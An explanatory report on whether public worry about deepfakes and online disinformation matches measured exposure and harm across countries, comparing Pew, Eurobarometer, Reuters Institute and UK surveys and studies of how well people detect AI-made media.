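# Does public worry about synthetic media track actual exposure and harm across countries?

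## What it would mean for worry to track exposure and harm

Synthetic media are images, audio or video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known kind is the deepfake, which shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Pollsters in dozens of countries ask people how much they worry about false information online, and recently some have also asked about AI-made fakes. Most people say they are worried. Other researchers try to measure how much false or AI-made content people see and how it affects them. Their findings do not neatly match the poll results.

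In two cases, public worry does not match reported targeting or measured exposure. *False information online as a threat* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reported that majorities in 24 of 25 countries call false information online a major threat to their country. The exception was Israel, at 43%, although fact-checkers and journalists often describe it as a target of deepfakes. In the European Union, Spaniards worry most about disinformation, with 85% "highly worried" in a European Parliament poll of November 2025, according to *Eurobarometer Autumn 2025 Survey* (Tsoulou Malakoudi, Alpoegger and colleagues, 2026). Yet when fact-checkers sampled TikTok posts on contested public topics a month earlier, they judged about 17% false or misleading in Spain and about 39% in France, according to Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of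 the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026).

Neither fact proves that anyone worries too much or too little. Pew did its interviews in spring 2025, before the June war between Israel and Iran brought a wave of fakes about Israel, and TikTok is one of many platforms. The question is also difficult partly because "false information", "exposure" and "target" each cover several things.

### What counts as a fake

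Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intent behind it. Many writers reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods spread on purpose, but a fact-checker usually cannot tell the intent from a single post. Science Feedback acknowledges this and counts both together. "Disinformation" is the right word only where someone has established an intent to deceive, or where a poll question used it.

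Misinformation and synthetic media overlap, but plenty of each falls outside the other.

| Case | Synthetic media? | Deepfake? | Misinformation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satirical clip of a president singing, with a visible AI label | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real photo of a Chilean pilot, captioned as an Israeli captured in Iran | No | No | Yes |
| AI-made video of an attack that really happened | Yes | No | In part |
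| AI-made "doctor" who says honey raises testosterone | Yes | No | Yes |

The singing president is an invented example, and its place in the table depends on the label. If someone crops out the label and posts the clip as news, it becomes misinformation. Satire also makes surveys and measurements differ without either being wrong. Science Feedback leaves satirical posts out of its calculation, but someone answering a pollster's question about deepfakes would be right to mention the clip.

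The example of the pilot comes from *Israel-Iran misinformation is circulating online*, a list of false claims that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact compiled during the conflict. It took only a new caption to make, not AI. A rule requiring labels on AI-generated images would not cover it, but it is clearly the kind of "false information online" that Pew asks about.

An AI-made video of a true event is the hardest case. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, describes a likely example in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026). Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. The attack had taken place, but forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated. Viewers who concluded that the prison had been attacked were correct, but those who took the video as a recording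 of the attack were probably wrong. Whether a fact-checker counts the video as false will depend on which of those two claims they rate.

The honey doctor, a YouTube avatar named "Dr. Isabela Navarro", appears in one of the AI-generated videos in Science Feedback's sample. The avatar depicts no real person, so it is not a deepfake in the strict sense. The EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines deepfakes more broadly, to include realistic but false depictions of existing objects, places, entities and events as well as persons. The prison video could be a deepfake under that definition, and a count based on it would be higher than one based on the strict sense.

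### Worry, exposure and harm

Worry here means people's answers when a survey asks whether false or AI-generated content concerns them or threatens their country. Pew's respondents choose between a major threat, a minor threat and no threat. The Eurobarometer's respondents pick a number from 1 to 10, and everyone who picks 7 or above counts as highly worried, so the 85% in Spain includes both people who are fairly uneasy and people who are extremely alarmed. The Eurobarometer also asks about AI fakes separately from disinformation, but the EU-wide results for the two questions were almost the same, 68% and 69%, so it is hard to tell whether respondents were thinking about AI in particular.

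Exposure can be perceived or measured. Perceived exposure is how often people say they have come across false or AI-generated content, with no check on whether they are right. Yanatma (2026), writing for Euronews, reported that 36% of EU respondents in 2025 thought they had seen disinformation and fake news often or very often in the past week, up from 28% in 2022. Only 12% felt confident that they could recognise it. People who doubt they can spot disinformation can't reliably report how much of it they have seen. Measured exposure is based on samples that researchers have checked, or on records of what people browsed.

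A related quantity is prevalence, the share of a defined body of content that is false or AI-generated. It depends on which content is counted. Science Feedback counts only posts on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, not football or cookery, and divides the number of misinformation posts by the total number of misinformation, credible and unverifiable posts. If those subjects made up a tenth of what a French TikTok user watched, the 39% would amount to about 4% of that person's viewing.

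Harm is a bad outcome that synthetic media causes, such as someone acting on a false belief, losing money, or being abused through a fake that uses their likeness. Seeing the content does not count as harm by itself. In June 2025, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings, with text suggesting that the Israeli city of Haifa was falling. The clip drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters recognised it as AI-generated. Meta left it up without a label, saying that it did not contribute to a risk of imminent physical harm. The Oversight Board disagreed about the label because the clip posed a material risk of misleading the public. Both were judging risk, whereas establishing harm would require finding people who did something, or lost something, because of the clip.

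The Haifa video also shows how loosely people speak of a "target" of deepfakes. It depicted an Israeli city, but someone in the Philippines posted it with English text, so the audience could have been almost anywhere. *The First AI War*, by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada, describes AI-made scenes of destruction in Israel spreading through Persian, Urdu, Arabic and Western social media. Ynetnews' *Without firing a single shot* covers a campaign of deepfakes and fake profiles in Hebrew, aimed at Israelis themselves. Only the Hebrew campaign clearly adds to exposure inside Israel. But Pew asked about a threat to the country, so Israelis could reasonably have counted deepfakes that foreigners see.

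### Three senses of tracking

Worry tracks exposure or harm when it rises and falls with either, across countries or over time. People who argue about this tend to mean one of three things: worry is proportionate to the problem, countries rank in the same order on both, or both change in the same direction over time.

Critics who call a public panicked or complacent mean that its worry is out of proportion to exposure or harm. Proportion is the hardest kind of tracking to test, because worry is measured as a percentage of people and exposure as a percentage of posts, and nobody knows what share of a population ought to worry when one post in ten is false. Researchers can instead ask whether a country with many times the exposure of another shows much more worry, or they can compare worry about different threats. Pew Research Center (2025) found that around seven in ten adults across its 25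 countries call false information online a major threat, about the same as for terrorism and for the state of the global economy. Someone who thinks fakes do far less damage than recessions will find that level of worry out of proportion. Euronews (2025), reporting the Israeli exception, pointed to concern about terrorism there, which may mean that people judge one danger against another even though Pew lets them call every danger major.

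The table uses three invented countries to show how worry can track exposure in one sense but not in another. Worry is the share of adults who call false information a major threat, and exposure is the measured share of the news they view that is false.

| Country | Worry, 2023 | Worry, 2026 | Exposure, 2023 | Exposure, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Northland | 50% | 60% | 2% | 1% |
| Midland | 60% | 70% | 4% | 3% |
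| Southland | 70% | 80% | 20% | 15% |

The countries ranked in the same order on worry and exposure in both years, with Southland highest and Northland lowest. But between the two years, worry rose by ten points in every country while exposure fell. Worry also was not proportional to exposure. In 2023 Southlanders encountered ten times as much false news as Northlanders but were only 1.4 times as likely to worry.

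Suppose instead that worry had dropped by ten points in each country over those years, from 80% to 70% in Northland, 70% to 60% in Midland and 60% to 50% in Southland. Worry and exposure would then have moved in the same direction, but ranking the countries by worry would give the reverse of ranking them by exposure. The claim that "worry tracks exposure" could be true or false of the same three countries, depending on whether the writer compared changes over time or country rankings.

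Rankings of a few countries can agree by chance. Two random orderings of three countries match exactly one time in six, and two random orderings of four countries, the number Science Feedback covers, match one time in 24. Comparisons over time can be distorted by changes in method and by the choice of starting year. Pew's figure for worry in Poland rose 20 points between 2022 and 2025, but Pew also switched there from face-to-face to telephone interviews. In Spain, according to the University of Navarra's *Concerns about misinformation have reached an all-time high*, the share of people concerned about telling real news from fake online rose from 62% in 2022 to 74% in 2026. The 2022 figure was a dip, so part of the rise is a recovery.

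### Three readings of high worry

The simplest explanation for high worry in a country is that fakes reach people there and hurt them or people they know. Researchers disagree, though, about how much harm there is. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes several camps. Some scholars find that misinformation has "limited or zero" effects on attitudes and actions. A school that grew out of their work holds that alarmist talk about misinformation itself does damage by lowering confidence in democracy and raising support for limits on speech. Others think that particular falsehoods have effects in particular circumstances, in fields from vigilante violence to public health. If this last camp is right, worry could be well founded and still bear little relation to the total volume of fakes, because a few fakes would cause most of the harm.

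If worry tracks exposure and harm, it should be higher in countries with more measured exposure or documented harm, even among countries that are equally anxious about everything else. It should also rise after a local wave of fakes and fall when the wave passes, and victims should be more worried than other people in the same country. A tenfold difference in harm between countries with no difference in worry would be strong evidence that worry does not track harm.

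Another possibility is general distrust, meaning doubt about true and false information alike. If so, answers about fakes would reflect a mood that affects answers to almost any question. The Eurobarometer gives this some support. Spain's figures were 85% for disinformation, 84% for wars near the EU and 82% for hate speech, and Italy, Spain, Cyprus and Malta come near the top on most of the poll's topics. Pew Research Center found that 34% of Hungarians who consider made-up news a very big problem are satisfied with their democracy, compared with 60% of other Hungarians. This evidence is only suggestive. Fear of war is anxiety rather than distrust, and some Hungarians may be dissatisfied with their democracy because they have seen a lot of made-up news.

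A cleaner test uses discernment, the difference between how often people accept true items and how often they accept false ones. Suppose a group accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, a discernment of 40 points. If worry rises and the group then accepts 50% of the true and 10% of the false, discernment is still 40 points. The group has become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false, which would favour the distrust reading. If worried people instead rejected more falsehoods and still believed true reports, their worry would look more like a response to a real problem.

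On the remaining reading, the main effect of worry may be to help people who want to deny real evidence. The legal literature calls the gain a person gets by dismissing authentic evidence as fake the liar's dividend. Factnameh describes an authentic video of an Israeli rocket hitting a busy Tehran street, which many people online dismissed as AI-generated regime propaganda. This example shows denial, but not that worry about AI caused it. The same fact-checkers describe a real photograph of a body in the Tehran rubble that some people wrongly placed in Syria, a kind of denial that doesn't depend on AI. This reading would be supported by experiments in which falsely calling something a deepfake persuades more people after they have read warnings about deepfakes, or by records showing that such claims are more common, and work better, where worry is higher.

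The three readings can all be partly true. The harm and distrust readings are competing explanations for worry, while the denial reading is about its consequences, so liars could still benefit from worry that began with real injuries. Some of the worry may also be about denial. *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), a survey of 1,403 people in the UK, asked how concerned they were about deepfakes' effects on the credibility of evidence and on trust in information, alongside fraud and election results.

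A country's worry can be modeled as W = a + bE + cD, where E is its exposure or harm, D is its general distrust, and a is the worry that would remain if both were zero. If worry tracks exposure or harm, b should be large, whereas if it mainly reflects distrust, c should be large and b close to zero. A country can have high levels of both E and D, and each may increase the other. People who meet many lies may come to distrust everything, and people who distrust the established press may look for news in places where lies are common. If E and D rise together across countries, a comparison of 25 national averages cannot separate b from c. Researchers would need to follow the same people over time, or change either E or D in an experiment while holding the other fixed.

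## Worry in cross-national surveys

Since 2024, pollsters have run at least six large cross-national surveys on false information or the platforms that carry it. Of these six, only the European Parliament's Eurobarometer has a separate question on worry about AI-made fakes. In the others, someone who calls false information a major threat may be thinking of a deepfake, a wrongly captioned photograph or a politician they believe to be lying. The results also depend on question wording and on whom the pollsters reached, and both vary a great deal.

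### What the surveys asked

For its annual *Digital News Report*, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at the University of Oxford asks internet users in 48 markets whether they are concerned about what is real and what is fake online. In the 2026 edition, 62% said they were, up four points from a year earlier. Concern was highest in Nigeria and Kenya, followed by the UK, Australia and Portugal. EMARKETER's *Social platforms overtake news sites, redefining digital media reach* gives the US figure as 65%. The polling company YouGov collected the answers through online panels between mid-January and the end of February 2026, according to the Reuters Institute's *Methodology*.

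Pew asks about the threat that false information online poses to the respondent's country, not to the respondent. *International Opinion on Global Threats* (Poushter, Fagan and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans, surveyed in the first four months of 2025. Across 25 countries, a median of 72% called it a major threat, 21% a minor threat and 5% no threat. Each country counts equally in these medians, whatever its population. In Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden, the UK, the United States and South Korea, more people saw false information as a threat than said the same of terrorism, the world economy, climate change or infectious disease.

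Pew has also asked people how big a problem made-up news and information is in their country. Pew Research Center's *Widespread global public concern about made-up news* reports that a median of 59% across 35 countries called it a very big problem, and more than eight in ten called it a big problem of some degree. Countries differed far more on this question than on the threat question. At least seven in ten people in Bangladesh, South Korea and Thailand chose "very big", compared with 19% in Singapore. Pew published the results in April 2025, but ThePrint notes that most of the interviews took place from January to May 2024, so the results are a year older than the threat figures.

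Eurobarometer interviewers asked 26,453 people in November 2025 to rate their worry about nine communication and society issues. One was "disinformation", which the questionnaire explained as false or misleading information, and another was "fake content created by artificial intelligence (AI), like deepfake videos or false information". Across the EU, 69% were highly worried about disinformation and 68% about AI fakes. These shares may be so close partly because both items mention false information, but the gap is wider in some countries. In Denmark, 64% were highly worried about AI fakes and 55% about disinformation, so Danes, at least, seem to have had something more specific in mind than falsehood in general. AI fakes ranked first among the nine issues in Denmark, as they did in Cyprus (84%), Luxembourg and Malta (both 79%), Finland and the Netherlands (both 73%), Belgium, Sweden and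 Germany. In Estonia, more people were highly worried about disinformation (51%) than about AI fakes (47%).

In a survey of 30 countries by the market research company Ipsos (2026), 77% of respondents considered disinformation a real threat. Ipsos described disinformation as the deliberate spread of false or misleading information to influence public opinion. This excludes honest mistakes, so it is narrower than what the Eurobarometer asked about under the same name.

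Pew's latest survey, *Across the Globe, People Increasingly Say Social Media Is Harming Democracy* (Fagan, 2026), is less directly relevant to synthetic media. It covers 42,151 people in 36 countries plus a US sample. Most of them think social media leads to manipulation and division, but most also say it informs people and gives them a voice in politics. According to AsiaOne's *Social media harms democracy by spreading rumours, survey shows* (2026), 64% of Americans held the negative view, which was more common in richer countries. A person could hold that view because of harassment or party quarrels and have no opinion on fakes.

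| Survey | Interviews | Countries | What people were judging | Main result | Asks about AI fakes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters Institute | Jan–Feb 2026 | 48 markets | Own concern about what is real and fake online | 62% concerned | No |
| Poushter and colleagues | Jan–Apr 2025 | 25 | False information online as a threat to the country | Median 72% "major threat" | No |
| Pew Research Center | Mostly Jan–May 2024 | 35 | Made-up news as a problem in the country | Median 59% "very big problem" | No |
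| Tsoulou Malakoudi and colleagues | Nov 2025 | 27 (EU) | Own worry, from 1 to 10 | 69% disinformation, 68% AI fakes | Yes, as a separate item |
| Ipsos | Published Nov 2026 | 30 | Deliberate disinformation as a threat | 77% "real threat" | No |
| Fagan | Published Oct 2026 | 37 | Social media's effect on democracy | Views more negative than before | No |

### How the wording moves the numbers

Australian surveys suggest that measured worry depends heavily on the question asked. In 2022, 90% of Australians told Pew that the internet and social media had made people easier to manipulate with false information, and 66% called false information online a major threat, according to *Is democracy being eaten alive by social media*, published by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In 2024, only 36% called made-up news a very big problem. In 2026, Australia was near the top of the Reuters Institute's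 ranking. Opinion may have moved a little, but Pew saw no large swings in most countries between 2022 and 2025, so the questions probably account for most of the difference.

In the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, about a third of respondents or fewer told Pew in 2024 that made-up news was a very big problem in their country, yet a year later false information online topped the list of threats in all three. One explanation is that a "problem in our country" is already visible, whereas a "threat" may lie in the future or come from abroad. A Swede could reasonably believe that Swedish news is mostly honest and that foreign falsehoods endanger Sweden. The Reuters Institute's question differs from both, since someone can agree with it merely because they find it hard to tell what is real, whatever they think of the state of the country.

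The reported level of worry depends as much on the cut-off point as on the question's wording. The Eurobarometer's 69% covers ratings of 7 to 10. Another 19% gave a 5 or a 6, which the analysts call moderately worried, and including them would raise the share of Europeans worried about disinformation to 88%. Pew's question about made-up news gives 59% or more than 80%, depending on whether "moderately big" answers are included.

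These differences can reverse a country's relative position. In the Eurobarometer, which used a ten-point scale, 58% of Germans were highly worried about AI fakes. No other item on the list scored higher in Germany, so at most 58% were highly worried about disinformation, well below the EU figure. Pew's survey earlier the same year offered three options. In it, 89% of Germans with an unfavourable view of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) called false information a major threat, as did 55% of those with a favourable view. If a quarter of Germans viewed the party favourably, the national figure would be about 80%, well above Pew's median.

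News reports often drop the survey's wording. The Olive Press' headline for the Spanish results of the Reuters Institute's survey, *Three in four people in Spain now doubt the truth* (2026), replaced "concern" with "doubt". But a person can be concerned about fakes and still fully trust the few news sites they read every day.

Claims that disinformation is the public's top concern need the same caution. Hess's Euronews article, *Europeans see wars and disinformation as top concerns, Eurobarometer survey finds*, puts worry about disinformation in the EU at 69%, only slightly above hate speech, AI fakes and data protection (all 68%) and terrorism and threats to free speech (both 67%). Ipsos ranks disinformation first among the threats it asked about, one point ahead of hacking. With gaps this small, people seem to be about equally worried about several threats, and a slightly different sample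 could easily put another one first.

### Who answered, and how

Nigeria and Kenya top the Reuters Institute's list, but their samples do not represent either country. YouGov surveyed only people aged 18 to 50 there, mostly in English. The samples in India and South Africa also represent younger English speakers rather than the whole nation. The Reuters Institute warns against treating the data as nationally representative and recommends caution in comparing markets where many people are offline.

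Suppose, as an invented example, that YouGov can reach four in ten adults in one of these countries, and that 80% of those adults are concerned. If the other adults are equally concerned, the national figure is also 80%. If only 40% of them are concerned, the national figure drops to 56%, and the country would move from the top of the table to below the average.

Such a large gap is probably unrealistic. The Eurobarometer includes people who had not used an online platform in the past week, and 57% of them were highly worried about AI fakes, compared with 68% of users. That 11-point gap would shift the result in the invented example by about seven points. Rural Kenyans may differ from offline Europeans, who are likely to be old. But Pew's surveys, which aim to represent all adults, also find high worry in the region. In the 2024 survey, at least half the public in every sub-Saharan African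 country included called made-up news a very big problem. Pew also found in 2025 that Kenyans over 50, whom YouGov left out, were more likely than young adults to see false information as a major threat. High worry in Kenya and Nigeria is therefore plausible, although the Reuters Institute's data cannot establish their exact rank above the UK.

More than half of Europeans who had not been online in the week before the interview were highly worried about AI-made content, even though it circulates mostly online. Television, newspapers and relatives can pass on the worry, and sometimes the fakes as well.

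Pew's interview methods tend to differ between richer and poorer countries. In 2025 it interviewed people face to face in all nine middle-income countries. Among the 16 high-income countries, it used the telephone in 13, mainly online panels in Australia and the United States, and face-to-face interviews in Israel. Israel was also the only country without a majority answering "major threat".

That coincidence deserves more attention, because in Poland worry jumped by 20 points when Pew moved from face-to-face to telephone interviews. People who answer a pollster's call may differ from those who open the door to one, and the same person may answer differently without an interviewer in the room. But the method cannot explain everything. Face-to-face interviews found worried majorities in all nine middle-income countries, and in Hungary, where Pew made the same switch, worry rose by only nine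 points. About a tenth of Israelis gave none of the three answers. Excluding them raises the Israeli figure from 43% to about 48%, which is still the lowest.

### Whether worry is rising

Pew's median for "major threat" was 70% across 19 countries in 2022 and 72% across 25 in 2025, so the two-point rise may come from the new countries alone. A better comparison uses the 16 countries where Pew asked the question both times, ten of which showed no significant change. Worry rose in Poland, Sweden (by 10 points), Hungary, France and Germany (by 6 points each), and fell in Greece from 79% to 72%. The rises in Sweden, France and Germany are more trustworthy because Pew reports no change of method there.

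The Reuters Institute's figures show a wider and more recent rise. Worry went up by at least four points in every Western European market between early 2025 and early 2026. The institute's panels are not random samples, so it cannot calculate a margin of error and ignores differences of two points or less. A four-point rise in one market could still be noise, but rises of that size in every market of a region are hard to attribute to chance, though a change in the panels everywhere at once could explain them. The restrictions on the Kenyan and Nigerian samples, at least, did not change, as the institute described the same ones for 2025.

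These results are compatible, because Pew's interviews ended in April 2025 and worry could have been fairly stable until then and risen afterwards. The later period included the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, with its AI-made scenes of destruction, and much other news about AI. However, the Reuters Institute's question does not mention AI, so the answers cannot show whether synthetic media caused the rise. The Eurobarometer could in principle separate the two, but it gives no earlier figures for either item. In Pew's 2026 survey, views of social media's effect on democracy became more negative in 16 of 26 countries. This is consistent with a worsening mood, but the question also asked about platforms rather than fakes.

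### Who worries within a country

Adults aged 50 and over were more likely than those under 35 to call false information a major threat in eight of Pew's 25 countries: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Poland, Sweden and the United States. Younger adults worried more in Brazil and Turkey, although older people there were slightly less likely to answer the question, which lowers their figure. In the Eurobarometer, the share highly worried about AI fakes is 67% or 68% in all four age groups, even though older Europeans worry considerably more than the young about migration and drones.

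Education makes more difference in Europe. Among people with the least schooling, 62% were highly worried about AI fakes, compared with 69% of those with a medium or high level of education. For disinformation, the figures were 65% for low, 70% for medium and 73% for high education. Tsoulou Malakoudi and colleagues suggest that better-educated people may be more aware of the risks or may feel more vulnerable. They may also read more articles about disinformation.

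Worry differs more by politics than by age or education. In nine of the 25 countries, people on the left were more likely than those on the right to see falsehoods as a major threat. The gap in the United States was among the widest, with 82% of liberals and 60% of conservatives seeing a major threat. Israel was the only country where the right worried more. Supporters of right-wing populist parties in Hungary, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and the UK were less worried than other people, much as in Germany. But Poushter and colleagues found the opposite among supporters of Podemos, a left-wing populist party in Spain, 83% of whom saw a major threat, compared with 71% of non-supporters.

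AfD supporters are more likely than other Germans to call terrorism a major threat, so their lower concern about false information online does not reflect a general lack of worry. They may think false information is rare or harmless, or they may hear "false information online" as a phrase their opponents use for posts that AfD supporters believe. The 2024 survey gives some support to the second explanation. It asked about "made-up news and information" instead, and left and right differed little in most countries. People who distrust established newspapers can easily agree that news is made up, because they have those newspapers in mind. If this is right, two voters who both call made-up news a very big problem may be accusing each other's favourite sources.

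The Eurobarometer also suggests that worry about AI fakes is less partisan than worry about disinformation. Europeans with a negative image of the EU were slightly more worried about disinformation than those with a positive one (74% against 70%), but the two groups were nearly equal on AI fakes (68% and 67%). This may be because "deepfake" is a word for a technique, and neither side has yet made it a label for the other. A less partisan question would help researchers compare countries with very different politics, but a single survey in a single region is limited evidence.

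The Spanish results in the Reuters Institute's survey suggest that political gaps in worry can narrow. Worry in Spain rose from 69% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, and The Olive Press reported increases among previously less concerned groups, particularly men and right-leaning voters. A national average can therefore rise because worry spreads to new groups, even if the people who were already worried feel no different.

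### Worry for the country and worry for oneself

People can think that fakes endanger their country without expecting to be harmed themselves. Pew's question is only about the country. The Eurobarometer asks how worried people are, but doesn't specify whether they worry for themselves, their families or the public. A German poll asked about personal risk. YouGov surveyed 2,012 adults between 31 July and 2 August 2026 for eco, the German internet industry association. According to eco's *Deepfakes* (2026), 55% thought it very or fairly likely that deepfakes or similar AI manipulation would deceive them in the next five years, for example in a fraud. Only 28% thought it likely that someone would create damaging or abusive AI content about them.

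So more than half of the respondents expect to be fooled themselves. This is a little surprising, because people often assume that others are more easily misled by the media than they are, a tendency communication researchers call the third-person effect. The poll contains no question about other people, so Germans may still think their neighbours are even easier to fool. The example of fraud may have raised the figure, as most adults have by now received a scam message and can imagine falling for a better one.

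The 28% is lower, but applied to all adults in Germany it comes to more than 19 million people who think abusive AI content about them is likely within five years. The figure combines very different fears, such as sexual images and faked voice messages, and eco's summary does not split it by sex or age.

Both figures measure how likely respondents think something is, not how much it worries them. Someone may be sure that an AI-made video will fool them at some point and not mind, because they expect it to be harmless. Another person may think it unlikely that anyone will make a sexual deepfake of them and still worry about it a lot. The poll also ended on the day that the EU's labelling duties for deepfakes took effect, when the subject may have been in the news more than usual. In addition, eco has an interest in how legislators respond. In its summary, it calls for clear rules and warns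 against liability that would push platforms to delete lawful content.

The personal questions are still better for checking worry against harm. Researchers could ask the same 2,012 people in 2031 whether an AI fake had deceived or depicted them, although some victims of a good fake would not know it. There is no comparable way to check whether false information was a "major threat" to Germany.

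## Exposure as people report it

Pollsters also ask people how much false information they have encountered. For Eurobarometer's *Social Media Survey 2025* (2025), Ipsos questioned 26,121 people in the 27 EU countries. It asked how often they thought they had been "personally exposed to disinformation and fake news" over the past seven days, according to the English wording in data.europa.eu's *Spotting disinformation*.

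### How often Europeans say they meet falsehoods

The share of Europeans reporting frequent exposure ("often" or "very often") rose from 28% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. Another 31% answered "sometimes", and only 7% "never". Frequent exposure varied widely between countries. It was highest in Hungary (57%), Romania (55%) and Spain (52%), and lowest in Finland and Germany (both 26%). According to the French edition of the results, Eurobarometer's *Enquête sur les médias sociaux 2025* (2025), the share rose from 16% to 35% in Denmark and from 13% to 32% in the Netherlands, but fell by seven points to 48% in Bulgaria.

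Danes may have encountered twice as many falsehoods in 2025 as in 2022, or they may have become quicker to suspect them. The survey can't show which, because it measures only perceived exposure. Perceived exposure may be a poor guide to actual exposure. Only 30% of the French reported frequent exposure, a far smaller share than in Spain, but fact-checkers found a much larger share of misinformation in their French TikTok sample than in their Spanish one.

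Reported exposure falls with age, from 46% among the youngest group to 29% among people aged 55 and over. Some of that difference is probably real, since 65% of people aged 15 to 24 get news about politics and society from social media, compared with 27% of the oldest group. But in the same survey, younger people were also more likely to feel confident that they could recognise disinformation (71% of the youngest group, compared with 54% of the oldest).

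In the survey, 12% of Europeans felt "very confident" that they could recognise disinformation, 49% felt "somewhat confident" and 32% did not feel confident. Published figures seem to clash because Yanatma reports only the 12%, while the survey's key findings combine the first two groups to give 61%.

Eurobarometer's *EU challenges and priorities* (2026) asked 25,904 people a different question in online interviews in June 2026. At least several times in the past week, 57% had come across information they believed was false or misleading, 58% had come across information they were unsure about, and 42% had come across information they thought might be a foreign attempt to influence them.

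The surveys' figures of 36% in 2025 and 57% in 2026 do not establish a rise, because respondents in 2025 decided for themselves what "often" meant. Someone who noticed three falsehoods a week might well have chosen "sometimes". Including the "sometimes" answers brings the 2025 figure to 66%, above the 2026 figure. The June survey also left out people who are not online.

The 58% is the share of people who were unsure whether something was reliable, although the survey's list of key findings labels it "disinformation exposure". It would include people who doubted a true story because they didn't know the website.

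Many people never find out whether their suspicions were right. When Europeans come across information that might be false, 33% say they usually compare it with other sources, and 32% say they ignore it. In the 2025 survey, 29% said they read the comments to judge a doubtful post. But critical comments can make a true post less believable, according to research by Stöckel and colleagues that data.europa.eu describes.

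### What people in the UK say about deepfakes

None of these questions is specifically about AI. *Behind the Deepfake*, a survey by Tvesha Sippy and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, covered deepfakes in particular. The researchers recruited 1,403 adults online in mid-2024 to match the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. The answers are dated because the tools have improved a great deal, but few surveys since have gone into as much detail.

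Of these adults, 90.4% were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of deepfakes. Far fewer had personally met a harmful one.

| Type of deepfake | Say they have met one | Fear becoming the target of one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual, made without consent | 18.8% | 26.1% |
| Impersonating someone they know, for fraud | 9.0% | 60.7% |
| Other potentially harmful, such as health misinformation | 15.8% | 50.1% |
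| Showing politicians | 34.1% | Not asked |
| Showing actors, influencers or musicians | 50.2% | Not asked |
| Made for entertainment or education | 49.3% | Not asked |

Sippy and colleagues put exposure to harmful deepfakes at 15%. This is the average of the first three rows, not the share of people who had encountered at least one harmful deepfake. That share must be at least 18.8%, and could be as high as 43.6% if nobody had encountered more than one type. Even the higher figure is less than half the share who were concerned.

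Men were more likely than women to report encountering every type except the fraudulent one, while women were more likely to fear becoming a target of all three harmful types. Sexual deepfakes mostly depict women, so men who have seen one may have little reason to expect to be depicted themselves, and women may fear being depicted without having seen one.

The most useful part of the survey checks people's memory. The researchers listed six political deepfakes that had circulated in the UK, such as an audio clip of Keir Starmer swearing at staff, and five they had invented, including a video of David Cameron withdrawing support for Ukraine. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had encountered each real deepfake, and 3.5% said the same of each invented one. The difference, about 5.7% allowing for rounding, is an estimate of true exposure. If people misremember real and invented items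 equally often, more than a third of the claims about the real deepfakes were mistaken.

The check works only for named items, so it cannot correct the figures in the table, where people had to decide for themselves what counted as a deepfake. Respondents had also just answered questions about their worries, which may have made them more likely to recall a deepfake.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, which asked whether people had ever seen a deepfake, and the nearest equivalents ask about different periods. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen a deepfake in the previous six months, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2024). Only 9% felt confident that they could spot one. In March 2026, Which? (2026), a UK consumer organisation, surveyed 514 adults. Half of those who use social media believed they saw deepfake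 videos at least once a day, according to Rayo's *Realistic deepfakes leave people at the ‘mercy of scammers’*. People in Britain probably do see more deepfakes than in 2024, but these surveys can't establish a trend.

### How well people spot AI-made media

People underreport their exposure when they miss convincing fakes and overreport it when they mistake real material for fake. Experimenters measure both errors by showing people a mixture of real and AI-made items and asking which is which. If half the items are AI-made, guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

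People's accuracy with still images is close to that level. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people whether portraits were real or AI-generated. Half the portraits came from the image generator Midjourney, and people were right 54% of the time. Pavão picked the most realistic generated portraits, so the average fake online may be easier to spot.

Video is somewhat easier. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, showed 973 American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were 62.5% accurate and hardly favoured either answer, so they probably misjudged more than a third of both the real and the fake clips. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found 60% accuracy among 87 people, but participants recognised only 43% of the clips that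 Veo 3 had made from a written description, which is worse than random guessing.

The Which? test fits this pattern, although the news coverage made the results sound worse. Each person saw three clips from a set of two real and two fake. Seven in ten "failed", meaning they got at least one clip wrong, according to The Independent's *Most people cannot spot AI deepfakes in scam test, survey finds* (2026). If everyone had guessed, about 87% would have failed. The article also reports that 8% got none right and 21% got only one right. Together, these figures imply an average accuracy of about 64%.

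The evidence for speech is mixed. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Listeners did better than chance in all three that used voices, and in one of these, Korean listeners were right 75.4% of the time. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which people mistook an AI voice clone for the real speaker in 80% of cases. The tasks probably differ, since noticing that a voice sounds artificial is different from noticing that it belongs to someone else.

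Ramos concludes that people are generally no better than chance, but this partly reflects how small some of the studies were. Only eight of the 34 accuracy estimates in the review were clearly above 50%. Several studies had 20 raters or fewer, and with 20 raters a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true figure between about 39% and 78%.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often people call real things fake, which is the error that matters most for self-reports. The table separates the two. Someone who guessed would score 50% in both columns.

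| Study | Material | Fakes spotted | Real items called fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pavão | Portraits | 52% | 44% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Silent video clips | 57% | 36% |
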